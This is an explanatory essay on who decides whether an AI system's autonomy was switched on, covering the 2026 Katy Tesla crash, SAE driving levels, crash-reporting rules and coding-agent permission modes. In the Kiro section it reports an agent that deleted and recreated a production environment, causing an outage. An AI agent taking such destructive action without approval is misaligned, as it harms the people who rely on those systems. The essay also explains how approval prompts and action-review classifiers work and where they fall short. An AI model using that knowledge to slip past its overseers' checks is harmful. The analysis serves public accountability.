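# Who decides when an AI system's autonomy has switched on or off

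## What it means for a system's autonomy to be on

A partly autonomous machine or program does some of its work without a person directing each step and leaves the rest to a person. The best-known examples are cars that steer themselves under a driver's supervision, and newer ones include software agents that write and run code. Most of these systems have modes that somebody can switch on and off, and after an accident people want to know whether the autonomous part was on. People gave several answers to that question after a fatal car crash in Texas in 2026.

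On the evening of 19 June, a Tesla Model 3 drove straight off the end of Rose Hollow Lane, a residential street in Katy, near Houston. It hit a brick house at more than 70 mph, on a street with a 30 mph limit, and killed Martha Avila, 76. The driver, who was delivering for DoorDash, told police he had been using Full Self-Driving (FSD), the Tesla feature that steers, brakes and accelerates along a whole route. According to Reuters' *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home* (2026), he told paramedics the car was on "Autopilot", Tesla's older and simpler feature, and said he had "passed out".

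Tesla disputed this. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, posted on 22 June that FSD "drives slowly through neighborhood streets" and that this was a high-speed crash. Ashok Elluswamy, who runs Tesla's AI software, wrote that the driver "manually overrode self-driving" by flooring the accelerator. Electrek read Elluswamy's post as a concession in *Tesla admits FSD was on in fatal Texas crash* (2026).

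On 15 July the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, wrote in *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) that the driver "had engaged" FSD at the time of the crash, and on the same page that he "manually overrode" it before the crash by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The page is preliminary, and the NTSB has yet to determine a probable cause. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, also has an open investigation. Neither agency appears to have published a further finding on the Katy crash by early December 2026.

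The driver's statement about the feature, Elluswamy's post and both NTSB sentences can all be true, because "on" can refer to the setting somebody selected, the function controlling the machine at that instant, the party able to intervene, or the party the law holds responsible. Whether the system was on at Katy depends on which of these is meant.

### The setting and the controls

Drivers switch on Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) in two steps. According to the owner's manual page *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, the driver first enables the feature from a menu while the car is parked, and later starts it by pressing a scroll button on the steering wheel. Between the two steps, the feature is available but idle. Another edition of the page, of the same title, describes a grey steering-wheel icon for the idle state and a blue one for when FSD is "engaged and actively controlling" the car.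 Vehicle regulators also use "engaged" for an automation feature that is switched on, though its exact meaning depends on the rule.

A disengagement is the end of an automated mode, whoever or whatever ends it. The driver can disengage FSD by braking, pressing the scroll button or taking over the steering. It also disengages if, for example, a door opens, the driver's seat belt comes off or the emergency brakes activate. Tesla does not list pressing the accelerator as a way to disengage FSD, and suggests pressing it lightly when the car hesitates at a stop sign or traffic light. An override, in this sense, is a human input that takes over some or all of the control and may leave the feature on.

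The manual may not match the Katy car exactly, since Tesla warns that the feature varies by market and software version. The court documents are better evidence. According to Electrek's summary of the complaint, the driver first pressed the accelerator near a stop sign, which took the car through the intersection faster than FSD was driving it. Seconds later FSD put on the left turn signal and began steering left towards the next delivery, so the first press evidently hadn't switched it off. The driver then pressed the pedal again, this time to the floor. The NTSB has not addressed whether a full press switches FSD off when a lighter one does not. FSD was therefore on, in the sense of being the selected setting, when the driver began the second press, and it may still have been on at impact.

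Which function was controlling the car is a separate question, because driving involves more than one task. Tesla's Autopilot, for example, combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which holds a set speed or a set distance from the vehicle ahead, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Tesla's manual page *Autosteer* explains that a driver can press the accelerator without cancelling Autosteer, and that the car returns to its set speed when the driver releases the pedal. But when the driver uses the pedal to exceed a speed cap set by Autosteer, the car will not brake for obstacles it detects.

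Steering by hand has less predictable results, because they depend on the owner's settings. If the owner has set a single click to start both Autosteer and cruise control, taking the wheel cancels both, and the car becomes fully manual. With the double-click setting, taking the wheel cancels only Autosteer, and cruise control continues to manage the car's speed.

FSD is a single feature on the menu, and its behaviour under a partial override is less clear. Marquette University Law School's *Updates on the Latest High-Profile Tesla Crash*, written by a law professor, cites Benavides, a lawsuit over a fatal 2019 crash in Florida. Trial evidence showed that the accelerator had overridden the cruise control but left Autosteer working. The professor is not certain that FSD responds in the same way, but thinks it is probably somewhat misleading to call FSD "overridden" because of a foot on the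 pedal.

In the Katy crash, the driver controlled the car's speed with his foot, but it is harder to determine what controlled the steering. According to the court records described in FOX 26 Houston's *Records claim Katy Tesla crash suspect overrode 'self-driving' mode before fatal incident*, the wheel had started turning left under FSD when the driver pressed the accelerator, and then it turned right, towards the cul-de-sac where Avila lived. The published accounts do not establish who or what turned it right. If the driver did, he disengaged FSD, according to Tesla's manual. If the software did, FSD was still steering a car whose speed it no longer controlled. The wheel could also have swung back towards the centre by itself once nothing was holding it, though none of the accounts discusses this.

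### Supervision and the driving levels

A driver sitting with folded hands controls nothing at that moment but can still take over. Engineers classify automated driving largely by whether the system depends on somebody being able to do so. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sets out six levels in a standard called J3016:

- Level 0: the person does all the driving, perhaps with warnings or momentary help such as emergency braking.
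- Level 1: a feature handles either steering or speed.
- Level 2: a feature handles both, and the driver must supervise at all times.
- Level 3: the system performs the whole driving task in some conditions, but a person must take over when it requests this.
- Level 4: the system performs the whole task in some conditions and needs no person as a fallback.
- Level 5: the same as Level 4, in all conditions a human driver could manage.

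Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance, and Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving systems. Tesla classifies FSD as Level 2. A level describes what a feature is designed to do, so it does not change when the driver touches a pedal, and an investigator cannot use it to determine who was steering at a given moment.

The level can also seem inconsistent with what the car does. Tesla tells owners, "You are driving Model 3 at all times," on the same manual page where it explains that FSD changes lanes without asking for confirmation. FSD looks like an autonomous mode if that means a state in which the system chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one, but under the SAE classification it is assistance. A large part of the dispute is over which description should count after a crash.

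The Katy driver had a working brake and steering wheel, but if he really passed out, nobody in the car could use them to intervene. Hospital tests found no sign of seizure, stroke or heart attack, and investigators found searches on his phone such as "Tesla FSD too timid", according to ABC7 Chicago's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026). This evidence fits an impatient driver better than an unconscious one, but searches made before the crash cannot establish why somebody floored the accelerator during it.

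Electrek prefers another explanation, that the car did something unexpected and the driver, whose feet had been idle, reached for the brake, hit the accelerator and panicked. This is conjecture, and the driver could also have held the pedal down for several seconds out of impatience. Still, it illustrates why being able to intervene requires more than having the controls within reach. A handover, the transfer of control from machine to person, includes the time the person needs to become able to act.

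Someone who controlled very little can still be held legally responsible. According to the NTSB's summary of the SAE standard, a Level 2 driver must be "fully responsible for driving the vehicle", but an engineering definition does not bind a jury. Prosecutors charged the Katy driver with manslaughter; he had not entered a plea by mid-July. FOX 26 Houston's *Katy Tesla crash* reports that Avila's family sued both him and Tesla, alleging that both were negligent and that the driver-assistance technology was defective. The criminal court will have to judge the driver's conduct, and the civil court may also have to judge the design of a feature that he was overriding at the time.

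### Software agents

Software agents, programs in which an AI model works towards a goal by taking actions on a computer, such as editing files or running commands, raise the same problem. Each action begins as a tool call, a structured request from the model that the surrounding program either carries out or refuses. An approval prompt lets a person allow or refuse one such request. A permission mode is a setting that determines which actions may go ahead without a prompt.

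Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, has several of these modes. In Manual mode, the program stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. The acceptEdits mode allows file edits and common file commands within the working folder without approval. In plan mode, the model investigates and proposes changes, but normally cannot edit the source files until a person approves the plan. Auto mode removes the routine prompts, and a second AI model, the classifier, reviews actions in the person's place. The bypassPermissions mode skips nearly all checks.

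The four meanings of "on" differ here too. In recent versions, an interactive session starts in auto mode unless a setting says otherwise, so the user may never have chosen it. The deployer, meaning the person or organisation that puts the system to use, can choose another starting mode or turn auto mode off for everybody. The name of the mode doesn't determine who controls a given action, because a rule the user has written to force a prompt still applies in auto mode, and some actions run without a prompt in Manual mode.

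A person can also change the mode while supervising. When Claude Code prompts for approval of a command in Manual mode, one option may be to approve it and switch the session to auto mode. Someone who picks that option approves the command and stops approving most of the ones that follow. If a later command deletes the wrong files, "a human was approving actions" and "the agent was acting alone" will both be true of the same session, at moments a few seconds apart.

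The user can intervene by changing the mode at any time, but an action that passes the classifier may finish before the user has read about it. Anthropic warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and should not replace review on sensitive operations. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't settle who is responsible for any harm when users ignore it.

### What depends on the moment of switching

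Crash reporting depends directly on how "on" is defined. Manufacturers in the United States must report certain crashes to the government under an order that has its own definition of "engaged", and a crash that falls outside that definition may never be counted. When NHTSA opened an investigation of FSD in 2025, it relied partly on six such reports of Teslas that had entered intersections against a red light "with FSD engaged" and crashed. In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described further filings of this kind, redacted in ways that limit what the public can learn.

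Safety statistics also depend on when automation is counted as ending. On a product page also titled *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, Tesla states that cars with FSD engaged have seven times fewer major and minor collisions than cars driven without it. A collision rate is collisions divided by miles. Suppose the software drives for ten miles, the driver presses a pedal, and the car crashes three seconds later. If the pedal press counts as the end of automation, the ten miles are counted under FSD and the crash under manual driving. One such crash makes little difference, but drivers often step in because something is going wrong, so a rule that treats every intervention as an ending would tend to remove crashes from the FSD total while keeping the miles.

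Large sums can also depend on whether a system's autonomy was on. In August 2025 the Benavides jury put 33% of the responsibility on Tesla and 67% on the driver, who had been using Autopilot with his foot on the accelerator. The judgment came to about $243 million, and Tesla has appealed. An earlier Marquette University Law School post, *Yet Another Fatal "Autopilot" Crash*, draws the parallel with Katy and leaves open whether automation or negligent driving causes such deaths. An override clearly helps a manufacturer's defence, but it did not end the Benavides case, partly because the plaintiffs also attacked how Tesla monitored drivers' attention and where it let them use Autopilot. Those complaints do not depend on who controlled the speed in the last few seconds.

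The public assigns blame before any of this is settled. On the morning of 22 June, a story by Hemingway and Pereira (2026) ran under the headline *Tesla allegedly in autopilot mode crashes into house, woman killed*. By the afternoon, the headline had changed to *Tesla allegedly in driver-assist mode crashes into house, woman killed*.

After the NTSB's page appeared, several outlets claimed more than the investigators had. The headline of Condon's (2026) *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother’s living room* described a human as steering the car, although the NTSB had mentioned only the accelerator. According to a summary in The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*, the NTSB found that the driver, not FSD, had caused the crash, but the agency had not determined a cause. Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in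 fatal crash* reported that the NTSB said the acceleration "disabled" FSD, but the agency had written "overrode".

Somebody has to choose which meaning of "on" applies for each of these purposes and determine when the system stopped meeting it. The developer could do this, since it builds the modes and decides what each pedal press or keystroke does to them. A regulator could instead write one definition into law and apply it to every company. The third option is to use runtime records, the data a system logs while it operates, to determine who or what was acting in each case.

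## The case for letting the developer decide

Developers have a good claim to decide what mode a system was in, because they created the modes. Tesla's engineers chose to make pressing the accelerator an override and tapping the brake a disengagement, and they could change that in the next software update. Developers also know details that owners' manuals leave out, such as what the steering does in the half second after a driver lets go of the wheel. Outsiders who want to know what "on" meant in a particular version of the software usually end up asking them.

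### Levels follow the design

SAE International (2021) takes the same view in J3016, the main engineering standard for automated driving, which sets out the six driving levels. SAE explains that manufacturers assign a feature's level rather than measure it, because no test or set of tests could conclusively establish which level the feature belongs to. The level expresses what the manufacturer designed the feature to do, so users can know from it what part they will have to play.

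If a car drives a thousand miles without its driver having to touch anything, the feature could be Level 4, or it could be a very good Level 2 whose engineers are counting on the driver to catch a mistake in mile 1,001. The two cars behave identically up to that point. They differ in whether the design relies on a person, and it is the designers who know that.

Under this rule, misusing a feature doesn't change its level, which may look odd but is sensible. If the level depended on the driver's behavior, a Level 2 car could become Level 4 when its driver fell asleep. A user who improperly falls asleep in the driver's seat while using a Level 3 feature is still the person who is supposed to take over on request, and the feature is still Level 3. Similarly, a driver who stops watching the road while using cruise control "still has the role of driver", according to the scope section of SAE International's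 *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021).

Classifying a system by its design intent also restrains developers. A company that tests a Level 4 feature with an employee behind the wheel cannot call it Level 2 just because somebody is supervising. That matters for companies that want the lighter regulation of Level 2 while they develop a driverless car. This restriction is hard to enforce, though, because the best evidence of a company's intent usually comes from the company itself.

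Even the way a mode ends can be a design choice. SAE International gives the example of a Level 4 feature whose user asks to take over in the middle of a tight curve. The feature may release control gradually, as the user's steering shows that he is ready. For a second or two, neither "on" nor "off" describes the car well, and an investigator would need to know the release procedure to work out what the user and the feature were each controlling.

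SAE, however, describes J3016 as a convention that imposes no requirements, and did not write it to settle blame. It strongly discourages saying without qualification who "has control", because "control" has different technical, legal and popular meanings. Governments later attached consequences to the standard. In 2016 the US Department of Transportation took a fairly deferential approach, making manufacturers responsible for determining their systems' levels under SAE's definitions. NHTSA would still review each designation and tell the manufacturer if it disagreed, according to Mobility Engineering's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance*.

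### What Tesla's label decides

Tesla describes Full Self-Driving (Supervised) as Level 2, and the effects of this are clearest in California, where Tesla carries paying passengers in cars that use the feature with a driver in the seat. The state's vehicle code excludes driver-assistance systems from its definition of an autonomous vehicle if they cannot drive "without the active control or monitoring of a human operator". Tesla (2025) quoted that clause in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates paid passenger transport, and argued that the state's reporting rules for autonomous vehicles should not apply to services like its own.

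The label also limits what Tesla can offer. In a July 2025 statement reproduced in ABC7 News' *Tesla's Bay Area Robotaxi launch*, the CPUC said Tesla could not carry the public in an autonomous vehicle, even with a driver on board, but could carry them in a non-autonomous vehicle, "which, of course, would have a driver". Tesla did this under a charter permit, which Electrek notes is the same kind any limousine company gets. Calling FSD Level 2 therefore let Tesla run the service without the duties of an autonomous one, but committed it to paying drivers.

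Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, wanted the CPUC to extend some of those duties to Level 2 services. Companies would have had to file quarterly reports on trip times, locations, miles travelled and other details. Tesla replied that this would confuse two distinct technologies, burden the commission with "voluminous data of little value" and possibly discourage companies from using a feature that prevents crashes. It pointed out that the commission could ask for data on a particular trip and consult the crash reports that NHTSA already collects.

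Some of this is persuasive. Waymo was not neutral, since it would have gained if a competitor had to do the same paperwork. But NHTSA's crash reports are a poor substitute for the quarterly ones, because a crash rate can't be calculated without the miles driven. Electrek argues that if Tesla's Level 2 system were really safer than human drivers alone, the data would prove it. Trip records from one fleet of trained drivers could not show that much, but they would let outsiders check Tesla's figures in a way they can't now.

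Tesla did accept some duties, supporting driver training and telling passengers in advance that a Level 2 system might be in use. In a February 2026 filing, which Electrek published, it opposed Waymo's proposal that companies obtain each rider's consent before a trip, arguing that Tesla's customers already consent to the terms of service when they sign up. Tesla seems to believe that passengers should know about the automation but that it should not change the kind of service they are buying.

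The statute also doesn't match the standard, because California's exclusion depends on what a system is capable of, while an SAE level depends on what its maker designed it to do. A feature could become capable of driving unsupervised well before its developer chose to say so. California's Department of Motor Vehicles addressed part of this problem in rules it adopted in 2026. It may now use any relevant information to decide whether a vehicle has features of Level 3 or above, including demonstrations by the manufacturer, other agencies' reports and media coverage. Tesla's own classification is still evidence, but the department does not have to accept it.

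### How Claude Code's modes work

The argument from expertise is stronger for software agents, whose modes can change several times in a year. For example, when Anthropic introduced auto mode for Claude Code, the coding agent described earlier, the default was still to ask for approval of every file write and every shell command (an instruction typed to the operating system). This was safe, but users could not start a large task and walk away, as *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains. Some developers responded by turning the checks off altogether. Anthropic presented auto mode as a middle path. It was a preview for one type of subscription, and users had to enable it.

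It has since become the built-in starting mode. Anthropic says the change came in version 2.1.228 on most systems, at first for the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, and in version 2.1.283 for every plan. An investigator who knew the date of an incident but not the installed version could easily get the starting mode wrong.

The program starts in the mode specified at launch. If none is specified, it uses a saved setting, and if there is no saved setting, it uses the built-in default. However, a project's own settings file cannot turn on auto mode, so downloading somebody else's code does not turn it on. Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law start in Manual mode unless something else sets the mode. If auto mode is unavailable, perhaps because Anthropic has temporarily turned it off from its servers, the session falls back to Manual.

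The modes' names don't fully describe what they do. In a scripted run with nobody to answer prompts, Manual mode blocks the actions that would otherwise trigger one, unless the user has set up another form of approval. The acceptEdits mode also allows commands that move or delete files. By default, bypassPermissions still prompts for or blocks a few actions, such as deleting the user's home directory.

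In auto mode, the program checks each proposed action in a fixed order. It first applies any rules the user has written to allow that kind of action, forbid it or require the program to ask first. It then allows most actions that only read information, and ordinary edits in the working folder. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, the second AI model, which by default blocks production deployments, mass deletion of cloud storage and the destruction of resources the agent did not create, among many other things. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and can try another approach.

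The classifier works from limited information. When Claude Code sends it an action to check, it receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of the agent's tool calls, but not the results of those calls. Anthropic leaves out the results so that hostile text in a file or web page cannot manipulate the classifier directly. If a user writes "don't push", meaning "don't upload your changes", the classifier treats this as a reason to block uploads. But it rereads the conversation for each check, so the instruction can be lost when the program condenses a long conversation to save space. The user might then honestly report having forbidden an action when the system no longer had a record of the instruction.

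After the classifier has blocked three actions in a row, or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and control returns to the user through prompts. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action. (Agents that hand back a risky step raise a separate problem, because a human then makes the last decision before any harm.) If no user is present to take control, the blocked action does not happen and the agent carries on with its work.

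In auto mode, an attempt to delete a critical folder brings up a terminal prompt with a two-minute countdown, and the program blocks the deletion if nobody answers in time. A prompt therefore doesn't prove that anyone was there to read it.

The documentation for plan mode supports the developer's claim to expertise. In this mode, the agent is supposed to propose changes without making them, but the program does not enforce that restriction if the user opened a terminal session with bypassPermissions available. The agent still has instructions not to edit, but any edit it attempts will go through without a prompt. Someone who saw "plan mode" on the screen and concluded that the agent could not have changed a file would be mistaken, and would find it hard to know why without the developer's explanation.

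Anthropic cannot necessarily say what happened in a particular session, because the people who deploy the agent can change what auto mode does. They can describe in plain language which destinations the classifier should trust and which actions it should block. Writing a new list of blocked actions removes the built-in ones unless the list includes a marker that keeps them. An individual developer can also add an exception that overrides some of an organisation's rules, though not the strictest. Two sessions running the same version in auto mode could therefore have very different protections.

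Anthropic also uses the modes to assign responsibility. The first time someone starts an interactive session with bypassPermissions enabled, a dialog asks them to accept responsibility for actions taken without permission checks, and the program closes if they decline. The warning is fair, and it would be strange to let users turn off the checks without one. But its terms reflect the developer's own view of who should answer for the results, and users can't negotiate them.

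### Cursor's alternative

Cursor, a rival coding tool, has a similar mode called Auto-review. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, the company's account of the design by Gomes and McPeak, describes autonomy as "more like a dial than a switch". The agent acts freely when little is at stake and is more restricted when an action could do serious harm. As with Claude Code, a classifier reviews some actions before they run and returns an explanation when it blocks one. Auto-review is the default for new users, but existing users have to turn it on.

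The two classifiers use different information. Cursor's can open files in the user's workspace before deciding, because a command to run a script may be harmless or disastrous depending on what the script contains. Claude Code's classifier does not receive the contents of files the agent has read, which makes it harder to deceive but may leave it with less evidence for its decision. Both approaches seem reasonable, but "a classifier approved it" describes a different check in each product.

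Gomes and McPeak report that the classifier blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of conversations in this mode interrupt the user at least once. They compare the 4% with the roughly 40% of actions previously blocked for some business customers. The comparison is loose because many actions never reach the classifier and so aren't counted in the 4%. These figures also measure convenience more than safety. Cursor tested the classifier on 6,122 labelled examples from its own developers' sessions, plus invented dangerous cases, but Gomes and McPeak don't report how often it let dangerous actions through.

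If autonomy is a matter of degree, an investigator would want to know whether the action that caused harm went to a person, to the classifier or to neither, and asking whether autonomy was "on" during the session may be the wrong question. The developer can explain how the system makes that choice, but finding out where a given action went requires looking at what happened in the session.

### The Kiro interruption

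A service interruption at Amazon in mid-December 2025 shows what can happen when a developer classifies an incident after the fact. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division, sells a coding agent called Kiro and uses it internally. A tool that lets AWS customers examine their costs went down for 13 hours after engineers allowed Kiro to make certain changes. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that the agent had decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment".

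Amazon rejected this account in a published reply, attributing the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It argued that a misconfigured role could cause the same problem with any developer tool or manual action. It also stressed that the event was small, affecting one service in one of 39 regions, and that no customers got in touch about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that it was "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue" and that Kiro by default requests authorisation before taking any action.

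The two accounts are mostly compatible because they concern different settings. Access controls determine what an engineer's account can reach, while a permission mode determines whether the agent asks before using that access. The settings are independent, so Kiro could have acted without asking even if the engineer had exactly the right access. Amazon's explanation covers the access controls, but for the permission mode it mentions only the default, which is weak evidence of how somebody had configured the tool on a particular day in December.

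The published statements leave out whether anybody approved the deletion, which would settle the matter. If Kiro asked for approval and an engineer gave it, Amazon has a strong case for calling the deletion a human decision. If the engineer had let Kiro proceed without asking, the agent was in an autonomous mode, whatever was wrong with the access controls. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had "let the AI [agent] resolve an issue without intervention", which suggests the second possibility. But that is one anonymous person's description of two incidents, and it doesn't establish what appeared on the engineer's screen.

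Amazon is right that an engineer with the same access could have deleted the same environment by hand. Tighter access would have prevented the interruption in either case, so it was sensible to tighten it. But many failures have more than one preventable cause, and Amazon's argument does not address the possibility that the engineer might never have thought of deleting the environment. The remedy also does not fully fit the claim that autonomy was irrelevant, since one of the new safeguards was mandatory peer review for access to live systems. The Financial Times had reported that the engineers involved did not need a second person's approval, which would normally be required.

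Another complication is that Amazon both developed and deployed Kiro. Blaming "user error" kept the fault inside Amazon, since the user was an Amazon engineer, but moved it away from a product that Amazon sells. Amazon therefore has a reason to prefer this explanation, though it may still be true.

The parties disagreed about how many incidents there had been. The newspaper's sources described two, and it quoted Amazon as calling both user error. In its reply, Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. So the denial was accurate about AWS, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean there had been no second incident.

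A similar dispute followed in March 2026, over outages on Amazon's shopping site. According to press reports that Fortune (2026) summarised, internal documents had cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but somebody deleted the reference before a meeting about the outages. Amazon responded that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools, and that the incident's cause was unrelated to AI. Whoever deleted the reference may have been correcting a mistake or trying to make the problem look smaller, and outsiders can't tell which without the evidence behind each version.

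### When the company that classifies has a stake

California relied for years on companies to classify their own autonomous vehicle test drives. As of March 2024, the California DMV's *California Code of Regulations* defined autonomous mode as the technology performing the driving task "with or without a natural person actively supervising". Under these earlier rules, companies had to report a disengagement to the DMV when that mode ended because the technology failed or because safety required the test driver to take over immediately.

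The California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) required test drivers to be employees, contractors or designees of the manufacturer, which also certified their competence. So the person who took the wheel worked for the company, as did whoever decided afterwards whether safety had required the takeover. Google's first report, which covered September 2014 to November 2015, listed 341 disengagements and mentioned that routine ones ran to many thousands a year. Leaving out the routine ones is a legitimate reading of the rule, but it meant that Google made most of the decisions about which disengagements to list.

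Companies had a reason to classify disengagements in their own favour, because journalists ranked them by miles driven per disengagement. That figure was also a poor measure of safety, even when companies reported honestly. A company that tested on difficult streets and told its drivers to take over at the first sign of trouble would look worse than one that tested on empty roads and let its drivers wait.

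California dropped disengagement reports in the new rules announced in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The department's *Final Statement of Reasons* explained that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". It described the old reporting duty as covering any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones, which is noticeably broader than the rule Google had applied. If the agency and the companies could read the same duty so differently, comparisons between companies were probably never very useful.

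Companies must now report cases in which a test driver takes over because of a system failure, meaning a malfunction or degradation that stops the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. Industry commenters had asked for this measure, reasonably arguing that the old one produced too many reports about routine events, and the DMV agreed. But companies still have to judge what counts as a failure. If the software works exactly as its engineers wrote it but misjudges a cyclist's speed, and the test driver brakes, the company could call this a failure to drive reliably or conclude that nothing malfunctioned. The DMV can ask for more information about incidents on public roads, but only if it knows there was an incident.

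New York City's law on hiring algorithms gives companies even more room to decide whether it applies to them. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires employers that screen candidates for jobs or promotions with automated tools to obtain an independent bias audit, publish a summary and notify the candidates. But the law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human discretion. The city's rules define this as relying on the tool's score alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion or letting it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that regards the score as one consideration among several can decide that the law does not apply.

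Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The title refers to the difficulty of interpreting those numbers. An outsider can't tell whether an employer with nothing on its website is breaking the law, doesn't use such a tool, or has concluded that its recruiters are still making the decisions.

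The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city department responsible for the law had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. An employer in any of these potential cases could still answer that a recruiter had weighed the score against everything else and reached her own conclusion. Some employers may well be right, but checking would require evidence of how recruiters used the scores, and the employers hold most of it.

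## The case for letting the regulator decide

A regulator can take the choice away from companies by applying one definition to all of them. If one carmaker treats a press of the accelerator as the end of automation and its rival treats it as a brief override, nobody can fairly compare their crash figures. A common rule about when automation counts as on removes that difference, and neither company can change the rule with a software update.

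A regulator's rule is also written before the crash. Amazon described the Kiro interruption after it knew what had gone wrong and could tell which explanation suited it. A company that has to apply a definition published a year earlier has less room to choose. People who dislike a public definition can object to it in a consultation or in court, whereas nobody outside Tesla has a say in what its accelerator pedal does.

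A less obvious advantage, and probably the best part of the case, is that a regulator can define "on" differently for different purposes. It can use a broad definition to find crashes worth investigating and a narrow one to decide whom to prosecute. The drawback is that records based on a definition written for one purpose are poor evidence for another. A federal database may count a crash as "engaged" even if the software did nothing.

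### Which companies report which crashes

The main American attempt at a common definition is NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025. It applies only to companies that NHTSA names in an attached list, so car owners have no duty to report anything. The list had 106 entries in May 2026, including carmakers such as Ford and Ferrari, developers of driverless shuttles and trucks, and suppliers such as NVIDIA.

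The companies must report more kinds of crash for automated driving systems (Levels 3 to 5) than for Level 2 driver assistance:

| Result of the crash | Levels 3 to 5 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, a trip to hospital for treatment, an airbag deployment, or a vulnerable road user struck | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle towed away | Report within five days | No report |
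| Property damage likely to exceed $1,000 | Monthly report | No report |
| Less damage, but the automated vehicle crashed alone or struck something | Monthly report | No report |

A vulnerable road user is anyone who isn't inside a motor vehicle with more than three wheels, so motorcyclists count as well as pedestrians.

The five days start when the company receives notice of the crash. Notice can come from a news report, a customer complaint or a lawsuit, and the company can't wait until it has verified the facts. A company that fails to report on time, fully or truthfully can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

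All of this also requires the automation to have been engaged at some point from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended.

### What "engaged" includes

Tesla has to report a crash in which an airbag opens if FSD was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. For example, if a driver brakes, which switches FSD off, and hits a parked van 25 seconds later, Tesla has to report the crash, but not if 35 seconds have passed. NHTSA can apply this attribution window, during which earlier automation still counts as involved, without deciding whether the automation contributed to the crash.

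The agency widened the rule in 2023 so that "engaged" covers cases in which somebody tried to transfer control to the system within 30 seconds of the crash (the lawyers Walters and Watkins, 2023, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*). The current text includes such attempts "even if the attempt is rejected, aborted, or underway".

Suppose a driver presses the button for an assistance feature and takes her hands off the wheel. The feature doesn't start because the car can't detect the lane markings, and ten seconds later the car runs into a ditch. Under the order, the feature was engaged, even though it never steered the car. This is a strange use of "engaged", but it makes sense for an agency looking for defects. The driver may have thought the feature was on, and if many drivers make the same mistake, the design of the button or the warning is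 worth investigating.

The Katy crash shows how much argument the rule can avoid. According to the published account, FSD was signalling and steering only seconds before the driver floored the accelerator. The crash therefore falls inside the window whether or not the pedal press switched FSD off, and NHTSA can classify it without working out what turned the wheel to the right. But a jury couldn't determine from that classification who was driving, and a reporter who writes that NHTSA counts FSD as "engaged" in a crash should probably explain this.

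The definition also extends "engaged" to cover failed attempts, but it leaves the word's ordinary meaning undefined and doesn't cover how automation ends. Suppose a driver holds the accelerator down for 40 seconds while the car continues to steer itself, and then crashes. The manufacturer might argue that the car was no longer controlling both steering and speed, so no Level 2 system was engaged during the last 30 seconds. NHTSA could reply that it defines a Level 2 system as one that "can" control both, and that the driver had never turned it off. NHTSA's reading seems better, but the order doesn't settle the matter.

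### An order that has yet to become a regulation

NHTSA had to defend the order in 2026. Federal agencies need approval from the White House budget office to collect information from the public, and NHTSA's previous approval, granted in March 2023, lasted three years. The agency received fourteen comments, four of them from one person. It answered them in May in *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) and left the order unchanged.

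Most commenters supported keeping NHTSA's crash-reporting order for another three years. In *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that tests products, called mandatory reporting essential. One commenter wanted NHTSA to drop Level 2 systems from the order. The agency refused because Level 2 reports had informed many investigations.

NHTSA kept the 30-second window to allow for the time a handover takes and for drivers who are confused about which mode the car is in. It added that changing the window would make new reports harder to compare with earlier ones. This second reason is fair, but it would justify keeping almost any number an agency had already chosen. NHTSA invited more research on the question.

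The agency described the order as an early-warning mechanism that is not currently designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons between companies. It declined to collect the total miles each company's vehicles drive in routine reports, though it can request mileage during an investigation. This weakens the case for a common definition if the main reason for having one is to compare companies.

NHTSA expects about 3,700 crash reports a year for Level 2 systems and about 5,400 for automated driving systems, although carmakers have installed Level 2 features on millions of vehicles. The second total is higher partly because companies must report minor crashes only for the more automated systems. Comparing the totals could easily lead someone to conclude that driverless cars are more dangerous, but the figures can't support that conclusion. A fair comparison requires more than a common definition,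 although it does require one.

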